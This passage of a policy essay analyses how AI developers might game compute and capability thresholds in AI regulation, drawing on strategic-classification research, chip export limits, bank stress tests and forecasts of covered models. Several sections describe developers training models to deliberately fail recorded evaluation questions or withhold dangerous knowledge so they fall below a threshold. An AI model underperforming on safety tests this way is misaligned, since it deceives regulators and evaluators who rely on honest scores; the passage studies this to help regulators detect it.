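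The limits also left out a feature that became more important. The H20 was 20% faster than the restricted H100 at inference, according to *The H20 Problem*, a report by the think tank Institute for Progress. Inference had become central to AI development because companies used it for reinforcement learning and to generate training data. Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. Shortly after the report came out, Nvidia disclosed that the government considered these exports a violation of a separate restriction on chips for supercomputers. That restriction depends on how the buyer will use a chip, so it could cover chips that the limits missed, much as the EU can designate models that fall below its threshold.

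No technical design can prevent a government from waiving its own limits. President Trump has since approved sales to China of the H200, which has nine times more processing power than the export thresholds permit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Of all these cases, the export limits most resemble a compute threshold for AI models. They apply to the same industry, measure a technical quantity, and affect a few large companies that can redesign their products within months. Nvidia's redesign was also lawful, as shortening a training run would be. But Nvidia had more to gain than most developers would, because a restricted chip could lose it a market worth billions, while a covered AI model can still be sold. A developer would probably make a comparable effort only if the obligations threatened a long delay. Its response could also be harder to notice,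 because chip specifications are public, but a company that shortens a training run need not disclose its original plan.

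## Deciding how much of the criteria to publish

Nvidia could design a chip that fell 1.3% below an export limit because the government had published the limit. A regulator might hope to prevent this through *opacity*, which means withholding some or all of the criteria from those it classifies. Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy is not a robust solution, since details leak and outsiders can work out much of a rule from its results. Later researchers have calculated how much harm opacity does and found some cases where it helps.

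A regulator can hide four different things:

| What the regulator hides | What a developer could do if it knew | What a harmless developer loses by not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| The features that the rule measures | Change those features and ignore the rest | It cannot tell which precautions count |
| The position of the line | Stop just below it | It cannot tell before training whether the duties will apply |
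| The test questions | Teach the model to fail those questions | Little, if it knows which subjects the test covers |
| The dates of checks | Behave well on those dates | Almost nothing |

Most of the theory concerns the position of the line.

### When developers have to guess the line

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a rule-maker who designs a rule to withstand gaming and then keeps it secret. Subjects try to reconstruct the rule from examples, such as their friends' loan applications and the bank's decisions on them, and then change their features to suit the reconstruction. If *f* is the real rule and *f̂* is the subjects' guess, the *price of opacity* is

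err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

The rule-maker does better by publishing the rule if the error rate is higher when subjects respond to their guess of it than when they respond to the real rule.

Keeping the line secret can cause many classification errors even when developers guess it closely. Suppose that hiding a point costs every developer $1 million and that the regulator has set the line at 50, which classifies every model correctly when developers know it. If the line is secret and developers believe it is 52, the developer of a harmless model scoring 57 pays about $5 million to show a score just under 52, and the rule covers the model anyway. Developers of models between 50 and 52 do nothing, because they think they are already exempt. The two-point error therefore makes the rule wrongly cover every harmless model from 50 to 60, or 10% of all models.

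The damage is so large because everyone who hides points stops at the same place. Ghalme and colleagues define the *enlargement set* as the subjects who would get a different result if they responded to the real rule instead of their guess. They proved that the price of opacity is positive whenever this set's share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate. They also proved that everyone in the set would be accepted under the published rule but is rejected under the secret one.

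They tested this on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, using Hardt and colleagues' algorithm. Keeping the rule secret lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few examples, and by about four points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants also lost an approval that they would have received under the published rule. Applicants with few social connections were at a particular disadvantage. A startup with its first AI model would probably be in a similar position, while a large developer that has had several models tested would guess the criteria much better.

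These results assume a rule-maker who has already made the rule stricter to allow for gaming. A regulator that leaves the line at 60 and keeps it secret faces different risks:

| Developers' guess | Secret line at 50 | Secret line at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Two points too low | 2% wrongly covered | 8% wrongly exempt |
| Correct | No errors | 10% wrongly exempt |
| Two points too high | 10% wrongly covered | No errors |

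Opacity can help. For example, a secret line at 60 works well if developers overestimate it. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the price of opacity was negative, meaning that secrecy reduced errors. But when every developer has the same hiding cost and the regulator knows it, the regulator has little reason to rely on developers' mistakes, because it can publish a line at 50 and make no errors.

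### Publishing part of the rule

A regulator can also reveal part of the rule and withhold the rest. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models subjects who share a belief about how likely each possible rule is. The rule-maker can narrow that belief by announcing a set of possible rules, which must include the real one.

In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only subjects above 1.9 deserve acceptance. The effort of raising a score by one point equals the benefit of acceptance. If the rule-maker sets the threshold at 2, the highest possible score, and publishes it, every subject above 1 raises its score to 2, and the rule is right in only 55% of cases.

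Suppose the rule-maker says instead that the line is at either 1.8 or 2, and subjects think 1.8 is nine times as likely. Someone scoring 1.5 will raise their score by 0.3 for a 90% chance of acceptance, but not by another 0.2 for the remaining 10%, so they stop at 1.8. Someone who already scores above 1.9 needs less than 0.1 more to reach 2, and will make that smaller increase for the remaining 10%. Only the deserving subjects reach 2, and the rule makes no errors.

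This works only because most subjects hold a false belief, which they would presumably drop after a few rounds in which everyone at 1.8 was rejected. A regulator could use the trick once or twice, so it would be of little use in a law meant to last for years.

Other results in the paper don't depend on subjects believing something false. If subjects consider every line within a range equally likely, nobody games the rule once the range is wide enough. In the running example, a developer who thinks the line could be anywhere from 50 to 62 would spend $1 million to hide a point and gain only about $0.83 million in expected value. If the range is narrower than ten points, developers who can afford it hide enough points to reach the strict end. Announcing that the line is "between 50 and 58" therefore has the same effect as publishing a line at 50.

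Cohen and colleagues also found that, whatever subjects believe, publishing the whole rule minimizes wrongful rejections, while publishing nothing never leads to more wrongful acceptances than publishing everything. Nobody will make more effort for a possible acceptance than for a certain one, so uncertainty discourages both deserving and undeserving subjects.

This makes opacity more attractive for AI safety, where wrongful exemptions matter most, than for lending. However, the comparison assumes that the regulator would use the same line whether or not it published it. A regulator that fears wrongful exemptions could instead publish a stricter line, which developers could take into account when planning. The theorems also assume that there is a single score and that everyone has the same hiding cost and beliefs.

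### Drawing the line at random

A regulator can be unpredictable without keeping its method secret. It could publish the probability of each possible threshold, then randomly select one after developers have submitted their scores. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, showed that such a rule can outperform every fixed threshold.

In the simplest example, half of the subjects are qualified, and the others can fake qualification at a cost of half what acceptance is worth. Any fixed rule ends up accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, so it is right half of the time. A randomized rule can instead accept everyone who looks qualified and accept the rest with a probability of 50%. Faking then raises an unqualified subject's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That increase is worth no more than faking costs, so nobody fakes, and the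 rule is right in 75% of cases.

Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified subjects spend on changing their features. For a single feature and a broad class of costs, they proved that some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to game. The proof starts from any rule *f* and replaces it with

*g(x)* = max over *y* of {*f(y)* − *c(x, y)*}

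Under the new rule *g*, a subject with true features *x* gets, without manipulating them, the chance of acceptance it could have secured by its best manipulation under the old rule *f*, minus the cost of that manipulation. Subjects then gain nothing by gaming *g*, and *g* is at least as efficient as *f*.

Drawing the line at random deters hiding in the same way as a gradual scale. If exemption is worth *J* and the line is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of *W* points, each hidden point within the range adds *J/W* to the developer's expected gain. To deter hiding, that gain must be less than *c*, the cost of hiding a point, so the range must be wider than *J/c*. For example, a model scoring 57 would bear a fifth of the $10 million burden on a gradual scale from 55 to 65, and would have a one-in-five chance of bearing all of it if the line were drawn at random from the same range.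 A developer that cares only about expected cost would respond the same way to both.

The public might care which design the regulator uses. A model scoring 62 would have 70% of the full obligations under the scale, but a 30% chance of having none under the random threshold. The scale therefore seems better for duties that a regulator can divide. A random draw is more useful for a duty that can't be divided, such as an outside audit.

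When every developer pays $1 million for each point it changes a model's score, a line drawn at random from a range slightly wider than 55 to 65 misclassifies about 2.5% of models, while a published line at 50 misclassifies none. But developers of harmless models spend $50 million per hundred models to get under the published line and would spend nothing under the random one. If the regulator values each error at $10 million, the value of an exemption, the random line's errors cost about $25 million per hundred models, so the random line is more efficient.

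Random lines also become more accurate than published ones when hiding costs differ among developers. In the next table, half of the developers can hide a point for $0.5 million and the other half for $2 million.

| Design | Wrongly exempt | Wrongly covered | Total error | Spent on hiding per hundred models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published line at 40 | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | $62.5 million |
| Line drawn afresh each time between 48 and 72 | 3% | 3% | 6% | Nothing |
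| Secret line at 60; developers think it could be anywhere from 48 to 72 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Nothing |
| Secret line at 60; developers know it is between 57 and 63 | 8.5% | 0% | 8.5% | $50 million |
| Secret line at 60; developers know it exactly | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% | $62.5 million |

Every published line has a total error of at least 7.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points more than the random line's. The random line's range has to be wider than 20 points to deter the low-cost developers. A range of 24 points leaves a margin in case some of them can hide a point for as little as $0.42 million.

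A secret line would produce no errors while it stayed secret, but developers would work it out from the regulator's decisions. If they learned that the regulator had exempted a model scoring 57 and covered one scoring 63, they would know the line to within six points. Low-cost developers would then show scores of 57, and the error would rise to 8.5%, already worse than with the best published line. All of the errors would be dangerous models that escape the rule. If the line were random, developers could learn nothing about the next draw from past ones.

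A random line with a range of 24 points, even in its best position, does worse than a published line at 40 if the regulator considers a wrongly exempt model more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongly covered one. That ratio seems low for rules meant to prevent catastrophes. The remaining argument for randomness is that it spares developers the effort of hiding.

A random rule is also hard to sustain. Braverman and Garg proved that if a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the rule-maker will be tempted to abandon it. Once developers have shown their true scores, a regulator could classify all of them correctly by ignoring the random draw and setting the line at 60. Developers who expected this would start hiding points again. A regulator could make its promise to use the draw credible by holding it in public after recording every score, but courts might still object to treating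 two identical models differently.

Braverman and Garg therefore suggest adding noise to the features and keeping the rule fixed. A regulator can add noise to an AI test by picking its questions at random from a large collection. With 200 questions, the score of a model that can answer about half of the collection will typically vary by 3.5 percentage points between draws. A developer that wanted a 95% chance of scoring under 50% would have to bring the model's true score down to about 44%, instead of stopping just below 50%.

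The noise must be outside the developer's control. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a favourable score on each attempt, a developer who can run the test five times and report the best result has a 67% chance of getting one. A regulator that uses random questions should therefore count the first attempt or the average of all attempts.

### Giving less weight to data that developers can change

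A regulator that combines several measures also has to decide how much weight to give each one. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, argue that it should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than they seem to warrant.

Their rule-maker assigns a graded outcome, such as an interest rate or a search ranking, equal to *βx* + *β₀*. Here *x* is what the subject shows and *β* is the weight that the rule gives it. The subject shows

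*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

where *η* is its true value, *γ* is its ability to game and *m* is how easily anyone can change the data. Subjects therefore game more when the weight is higher. The rule-maker wants the outcome to match *η* and loses the square of any difference.

In the paper's numerical example, the best weight would be 1 if nobody gamed. A rule-maker who kept re-estimating the weight as subjects responded would settle at about 0.68, where the weight fits the data it produces. The best weight to commit to is 0.59. By the paper's formula, the average loss at 0.59 is 0.289, about 9% less than the 0.317 at 0.68. A weight of 1 gives a loss of 1, which is as bad as ignoring the data.

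The lower weight works better because the rule at 0.68 already fits the data as well as possible. Lowering the weight slightly from there hardly worsens the fit, but it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative.

The rule-maker again has difficulty committing to a weight. Once subjects have responded to a weight of 0.59, the cleaner data justify a weight of 0.74. Switching could reduce the rule-maker's loss to 0.258, but only until subjects expected the switch and gamed more. Publishing the weights makes it easier to resist switching, since everyone can see if the rule-maker departs from them.

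The EU's Annex XIII lists the features that the European Commission must consider when designating an AI model, but not their weights. This leaves the Commission free to use all the information it has, and it may discourage developers from concentrating on a single number. But by Frankel and Kartik's reasoning, a public commitment to give little weight to developers' self-reported benchmark scores would reduce the incentive to manipulate them. Their theoretical model uses a linear rule, which is closer to a gradual scale than to a single cutoff, so it supports giving these scores less weight more strongly than it supports any particular reduction. In that model, gaming makes scores less informative only if some subjects are better at it than others, which seems likely among AI developers.

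### The secrecy of bank stress tests

The closest real debate about how much to publish concerns the US Federal Reserve's annual stress tests of large banks. The Fed invents a severe recession, uses its own models to predict each bank's losses, and bases part of the bank's capital requirement on the result. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, but holding more of it is expensive.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyzes whether regulators should reveal the models they use to stress test banks. If they do, banks game the models. If they don't, banks may avoid socially valuable investments for fear of failing the test. A regulator can prevent this underinvestment by keeping the model secret and making the test easier. But some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks are very willing to take risks or if capital shortfalls are not very costly.

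AI developers could be cautious in the same way. With the threshold drawn at random between 48 and 72, a harmless model scoring 55 has a 29% chance of being covered. If the model is meant for medical research and the obligations would delay it by months, its developer might remove useful biological knowledge from it or drop the project. The price of opacity leaves out this loss because it counts only the models that developers build.

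The Fed has moved towards disclosure. Until 2018 it described its models only broadly, and in 2019 it began to explain certain equations and show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Groups representing large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, sued in December 2024 for more transparency and a say in the process. In October 2025 a memo from the Federal Reserve (2025) set out a plan to publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, along with the alternatives that staff had considered, and to invite public comment on the scenarios every year.

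Hintze (2026) reports in *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’* that the largest banks and some of the Fed's own governors had long wanted such changes. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in February that it would keep banks' existing stress-test requirements until 2027 so it could take public feedback on the models into account.

The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the rules are largely the same as the proposal. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their overall level much.

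Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reform, warned that it would significantly weaken the tests and therefore the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, thought the tests were becoming increasingly hollow and that the Fed should stop using them to set capital requirements and treat them as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. Banking groups replied that openness would make the tests more accurate and help banks plan.

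Nobody can yet say who is right about gaming, because banks have had little time to respond. All the large banks passed the 2026 test, but that was before the final rules. The banks' support for disclosure is not evidence for either side, since a bank would welcome it whether it wanted to plan honestly or to game the models.

Under the rules, the Fed will apply two different market shocks each year to banks with large trading businesses and count the larger loss. A bank that arranges its investments to survive one shock may then fail the other. An AI regulator could similarly publish how its tests work, run two that require different tricks to game, and use the more worrying result.

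### Fair notice, planning and leaks

Publishing a threshold lets developers know what the law requires before they act. It would be unfair to fine a company for crossing a threshold it could not have known about. A regulator that keeps the threshold secret can partly answer this objection by imposing duties only after it tells the developer that its model is covered. The EU's power to designate models works roughly this way, and a developer loses little if it has time to comply. But notice after training is too late for some precautions, such as protecting a model's parameters against theft during training.

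Planning matters most for compute thresholds because a large training run takes months to plan. A secret threshold would force every developer near it either to prepare for duties that might never apply or to risk an expensive delay. It would also do little to stop developers from trimming their runs slightly, since that saves them money anyway.

Secrecy also makes the regulator harder to hold to account. Outsiders cannot tell whether a hidden threshold is too lenient, or whether an official changed it to help a particular company. An independent body that knows the threshold could check for both, much as evaluators inside AI companies check evidence that the public cannot see. But the public would have to trust that body, and each additional person who knows the threshold could leak it.

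Leaks would also favour the largest companies. They talk to regulators often, hire former officials and have more models tested, so they would learn a secret threshold sooner than their rivals. Publishing the threshold gives every developer the same information at the same time. For thresholds set in legislation, these arguments seem decisive, and the EU and the three American states have all published theirs.

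### Public criteria with private test questions

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for test questions. Suppose a test of dangerous knowledge has 200 questions, each about a different fact, out of 10,000 such facts in the subject. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to forget or withhold those 200 facts. The model then scores almost zero but keeps 98% of the dangerous knowledge. If the regulator picks the questions at random and keeps them private, the developer has to remove about half of all the facts to halve the expected score. Secrecy therefore makes real improvement easier than gaming the test.

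The usual worry with ordinary benchmarks is *contamination*, which occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then remember answers that it could not have worked out, so its score is too high. Under a safety threshold, accidental contamination errs on the side of caution, because it makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The greater risk is that a developer uses leaked questions to find out which questions its model should fail. Keeping the questions private helps with both problems. It also helps with tests about weapons because the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous to publish.

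But when outside testers send questions to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer can usually record them. Suppose the regulator has 1,000 questions and picks 200 at random for each test. After three tests, the developer could have recorded about 49% of the collection. If its model can answer 80% of the questions but has learned to fail every one the developer has recorded, its expected score on the fourth test is 41%. A rule that exempts models scoring below 50% would then exempt it.

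The regulator can slow this down by testing a copy of the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor, or by retiring questions after one use. Retiring questions is expensive, because only experts can write good new ones about advanced biology or cybersecurity. But the regulator can publish the retired questions that are safe to release, which lets outsiders judge whether the test was fair and measured what it was supposed to measure.

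Keeping the test questions private does not stop a developer from training its model to do badly on anything that looks like a virology exam, so auditors still need to retrain a copy of the model or set it practical tasks. The questions also cannot be hidden from a developer that writes and runs the test itself, as the state laws allow. A law that relied on private questions would have to require an outside tester.

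The common compromise is to publish the criteria and keep the questions private. Judged by these conditions, it works well if the published criteria include more than the pass mark. Developers should know which abilities the test covers, how testers score the answers, how much computing power they allow for each attempt and how to challenge a result. Sample questions would help small developers prepare. Developers can't learn from any of this which facts to hide, and honest ones can use it to run a similar test early enough to change their plans.

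Secrecy is easiest to justify for the dates of spot checks, because knowing them in advance helps only a company that wants to cheat between audits, like the one in Burnat and Davidson's simulation. The regulator can still publish how many checks it will make each year, so that developers can budget for them and the public can see whether they took place.

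## Detecting gaming and updating the line after the rule is in force

Once a rule is in force, the regulator has to check whether the line still separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The line can fail because developers game it, or because better methods let them build dangerous models with less of whatever the rule measures. Dangerous models appear below the line in both cases, so the regulator can easily mistake one for the other. Audits and penalties help only against gaming. If methods have improved, the regulator needs to move the line even if every developer is honest.

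### When technology moves past the line

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Kaplan as saying that many took "considerably less" and adds that the totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment that "most" is consistent with the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26.

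None of the models below 10^26 is a "frontier model" under the three state laws, however capable it is. But the disclosure isn't evidence that Anthropic evaded those laws, since we would expect the same disclosure if the laws had never existed, though it doesn't rule out gaming either. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which save a company money whether or not using less compute has a legal benefit. A developer that trimmed its runs to escape the rule would have stopped just below the line, because cutting further has no legal benefit. And if Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26, it is a frontier developer anyway.

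Algorithmic progress suggests that the threshold of 10^26 operations is out of date. President Biden's executive order used that figure in October 2023, and New York and Illinois will begin to apply it in January 2027. If better algorithms still have the effect of doubling compute every nine months, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 5 × 10^24 by January 2027, a twentieth as much.

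Other trends increase the number of covered models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each compute line by the end of 2028. It assumes that the compute available for AI will grow about fourfold a year and that developers will spread it over large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
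|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast and Kaplan's disclosure are compatible, because a 10^26 line could cover dozens of models and still miss some of the most capable. The forecast may be somewhat high, though, because Kumar and Manning relied on public estimates of training compute, and Kaplan reports that such estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. On the other hand, their database includes only notable models, so they probably undercount the smaller ones.

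Regulators therefore have to lower the line over time to keep covering the same capability, or raise it to keep the number of covered models constant.

Kumar and Manning also studied a line that moves automatically to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that this line would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would help a small regulator plan its staffing, but the line has little to do with how dangerous a model is. If the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, the line would be at 10^26. If a rival then used 5 × 10^27, the line would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, although it would be no safer. Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which companies rarely publish.

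### The dispute over a 10^25 line

The draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026 took the opposite approach and set its threshold at a tenth of the states'. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic, which had circulated the draft in Congress, on the defensive. Critics attacked the bill from two sides, and only one side objected to the threshold.

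In the post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He then argued on 30 November that the proposed line of 10^25 FLOP was about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Small firms would then bear costs that large ones could absorb more easily.

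Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of this argument. Some models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations, less than ten times the proposed line, and a line at 10^27 would have missed them. The forecast also suggests that lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of covered models by 2028, a substantial increase but far short of covering "most of Silicon Valley".

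The point about small firms is stronger. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^25 run costs roughly $7 million, which many startups could raise. Those firms' duties would depend on the draft's $500 million revenue test. If the duties apply only to developers above both thresholds, most startups and any dangerous models they build would be exempt.

Safety advocates had different complaints, which Hashim (2026) sets out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least demanding audits. The Commerce Department would need a court order to block a dangerous model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois without letting the department set its own safety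 standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a post that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the draft had taken its definition of catastrophic harm from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider that definition. He also said Anthropic would revise the clause overriding state laws. Mowshowitz responded that some AI harms are irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards.

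Hashim's complaint about rigidity matters most for the compute threshold. A threshold of 10^25 would fit current models better than 10^26 does, but if only Congress could change it, it would soon be outdated too.

### Testing for bunching

A regulator that suspects gaming can start by testing for bunching just below the line, in three steps:

1. Choose a narrow band just below the line.
2. Estimate how many models would fall in that band without the rule, usually from the numbers further away on both sides.
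3. Count the models actually there, and calculate how often chance alone would produce at least that many.

Studies of this kind drew on thousands of cases from French firms and fuel-economy ratings, but an AI regulator will have far fewer. Subtracting Kumar and Manning's medians gives roughly 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as their method roughly implies, only about four would fall within 10% of the upper line.

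If four models are expected and they arrive independently, seven or more will appear by chance about 11% of the time. A regulator that treated seven as proof of gaming would accuse innocent developers that often. To keep false alarms below 5%, it would have to wait for nine models. But if gaming doubled the expected number to eight, this test would detect it only about 41% of the time. With 40 models expected, the same proportional excess (70 or more) would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

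The regulator can get more from the same data by also counting models just above the line, where gaming leaves a gap. Suppose it expects equal numbers on each side and finds seven models below and one above. Without gaming, the chance that at least seven of the eight would fall below is 3.5%, so this split is much stronger evidence of gaming than the seven alone.

Both calculations are optimistic. Models from one company often share a design and a budget, so three similar models may reflect a single decision. Estimates of compute can also be off by 30%, more than the width of the band, which blurs any cluster. Developers like round numbers, so a company might aim for 10^26 without thinking about the law. The regulator can check for this by looking for similar clusters at round numbers where no rule applies. It can also choose the band before it sees the data.

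### Evidence about individual decisions

Even when there is a clear cluster, the regulator needs records from before and after the decision to tell which developers changed their plans. The most useful records would be the original training plan, the budget for chips and data, and messages explaining any change. If a company planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, cut it to 0.99 × 10^26 a week before it started and recorded no technical reason, there is strong evidence that it gamed the threshold. A late switch to distillation or to a different way of counting compute would deserve the same attention.

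Some of these records may soon be easier to check. The workload logs that Dean and Larsen propose would show whether a run ended early. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and describes its plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal data. Evaluators could compare plans with results, although neither proposal was designed to catch developers who trim a run to stay below a threshold.

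The clearest documented case of designing around an AI-related limit is Nvidia's A800 chip. The evidence for models is much thinner. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the EU's AI Act, and the sandbagging experiments show only what a developer could do. METR disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, but this doesn't establish gaming because Anthropic's estimate was uncertain. Public compute figures don't establish it either, because they are too imprecise to reveal whether a developer trimmed a training run by a tenth.

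Trimming a training run to stay below the threshold is lawful. A regulator that detects trimming usually has no reason to punish anyone, but it has learned something about where to set the threshold.

### Why refitting the line may not lead to the best one

The obvious response to gaming is to collect new data and move the line to wherever it now fits best. This changes developers' behaviour again, so the data change too. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues named this feedback *performative prediction*, as Anagnostides and colleagues recount. If *D(θ)* is the data that appear when rule *θ* is in force and *ℓ* is the loss from each case, there are two different things a rule-maker could look for:

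- A **performatively optimal** rule has the lowest average loss on the data it produces. It minimises E[*ℓ(θ; z)*] with *z* drawn from *D(θ)*.
- A **performatively stable** rule *θ\** has the lowest average loss on the data that *θ\** has already produced. It minimises E[*ℓ(θ; z)*] with *z* drawn from *D(θ\*)*.

Once a rule is stable, the rule-maker sees no reason to change it, but a different rule might do better after subjects had responded to it.

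This happens in the running example, where obligations ought to begin at 60 and every developer can profitably hide up to ten points. Suppose audits eventually reveal which models are dangerous, and the regulator keeps refitting the line to the scores developers show. The table shows how many models, out of a hundred, developers have moved to just below the line.

| Published line | Harmless models moved below it | Dangerous models moved below it | What refitting suggests | Actual error |
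|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 10 | Lower the line | 10% |
| 57 | 3 | 7 | Lower the line | 7% |
| 55 | 5 | 5 | Stop | 5% |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | No need to change | 0% |

With the line at 60, the regulator finds ten dangerous models just below it and lowers the line slightly to catch them. Their developers hide a little more, and the regulator lowers it again. When the line reaches 55, five harmless models and five dangerous ones sit just below it, so covering them would create as many errors as it removed. The regulator stops there, with 5% of all models wrongly exempt. A line at 50 would produce no errors, but the regulator cannot see this because a lower line looks no better on the current scores.

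A regulator that started with the line at 50 would instead be tempted to raise it to 60. No developer would show a score between 50 and 60, and every exempt model would prove harmless, so a line at 60 would fit the data just as well and look less strict. But moving the line there would exempt the ten dangerous models again. Frankel and Kartik's rule-maker made a similar mistake when it kept re-estimating its weight instead of committing to a lower one.

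Refitting may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a stable rule if *ρ* = *Lβ/α* is below 1. Here *L* measures how far the data shift when the rule changes, *β* how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the rule or the data, and *α* how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. To illustrate roughly, suppose the first refit lowers a line by four points, and each move shifts the data enough that the next refit lowers the line half as far. The line drops by four points, then two, then one and so on, and settles eight points below where it began. If each refit instead lowered the line as far as the one before, the line would never settle.

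Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once *ρ* is even slightly above 1, finding a stable rule can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, a problem with no known fast solution. In the worst case, the number of refits that any refitting method needs grows exponentially with the number of weights in the rule. This difficulty is another reason to keep rules simple, though it matters little for a single line, which has only one number to adjust. The convergence guarantee does not apply directly to the running example, because a count of errors is not a smooth loss.

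### Learning what hiding costs

A regulator whose line is at 60 can move it straight to 50, the strategic optimum. Developers have left the scores between 60 and 70 empty, and the width of that gap is the number of points worth hiding, so the regulator can subtract ten from 60. Refitting the line to the current scores would ignore this gap and only find where those scores separate best.

If hiding points is harder for some developers than for others, the gap also reflects this. When half the developers can hide 20 points and the others only five, scores from 60 to 65 disappear, and scores from 65 to 80 become half as common.

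With few models, however, the gap is hard to measure. If there are 20 models, their true scores are about five points apart, so the first score beyond the gap will be around 75 instead of 70. The regulator will conclude that developers find it worthwhile to hide up to 15 points and set the line at 45, which wrongly covers 5% of models. Developers may also want to mislead the regulator. With the line at 60, the developer of a model scoring 66 could gain about $4 million by hiding points. If it doesn't hide them, and this persuades the regulator to leave the line at 60, the developer can later hide two points on a model scoring 62 and gain $8 million. With the line at 50, it would have to hide 12 points on that model and would gain nothing. One developer's restraint might mislead an AI regulator with only 20 models to study, although one applicant's restraint could not mislead a bank with thousands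 of applicants.

More general methods learn over many rounds. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong et al., 2018) studies a rule-maker who sees only the features subjects show, and doesn't know their true features or their costs. For a broad family of costs, it gives an efficient method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule, even when that rule's loss is calculated from how subjects would have responded to it.

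Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, assume that the rule-maker knows which changes subjects can make and ask how many mistakes it must still make. In ordinary online learning, a rule-maker with a list of candidate rules can follow the majority and discard every candidate that gets a case wrong. If one candidate is perfect, the number of mistakes is at most about the logarithm of the number of candidates. When subjects respond strategically, this method can fail in every round. The rule-maker can no longer tell from a mistake which candidates were wrong, because the subject would have shown different features under a different rule.

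The corrected method makes at most on the order of Δ × ln |*H*| mistakes, where |*H*| is the number of candidate rules and Δ is the largest number of alternative features that any subject can reach. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1. Each additional manipulation available to developers may therefore lead the regulator to make more mistakes, which is a reason to block manipulations as well as move the line. The method still has a guarantee if the regulator's list of manipulations includes some that are impossible, as long as it leaves out none that are possible.

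Ahmadi and colleagues also found that randomness helps only if the rule-maker draws the rule and shows it to subjects before they respond. The rule-maker's excess mistakes over *T* rounds then grow only as *T*^(2/3) × (ln |*H*|)^(1/3), provided that the order of cases does not depend on earlier draws. If subjects respond before the draw, the excess can grow in proportion to *T*. This seems to conflict with Braverman and Garg's argument for drawing a line after developers have shown their scores, but Braverman and Garg wanted to discourage gaming in a known population. In Ahmadi and colleagues' setting, the rule-maker is still learning and a hostile opponent may choose the cases.

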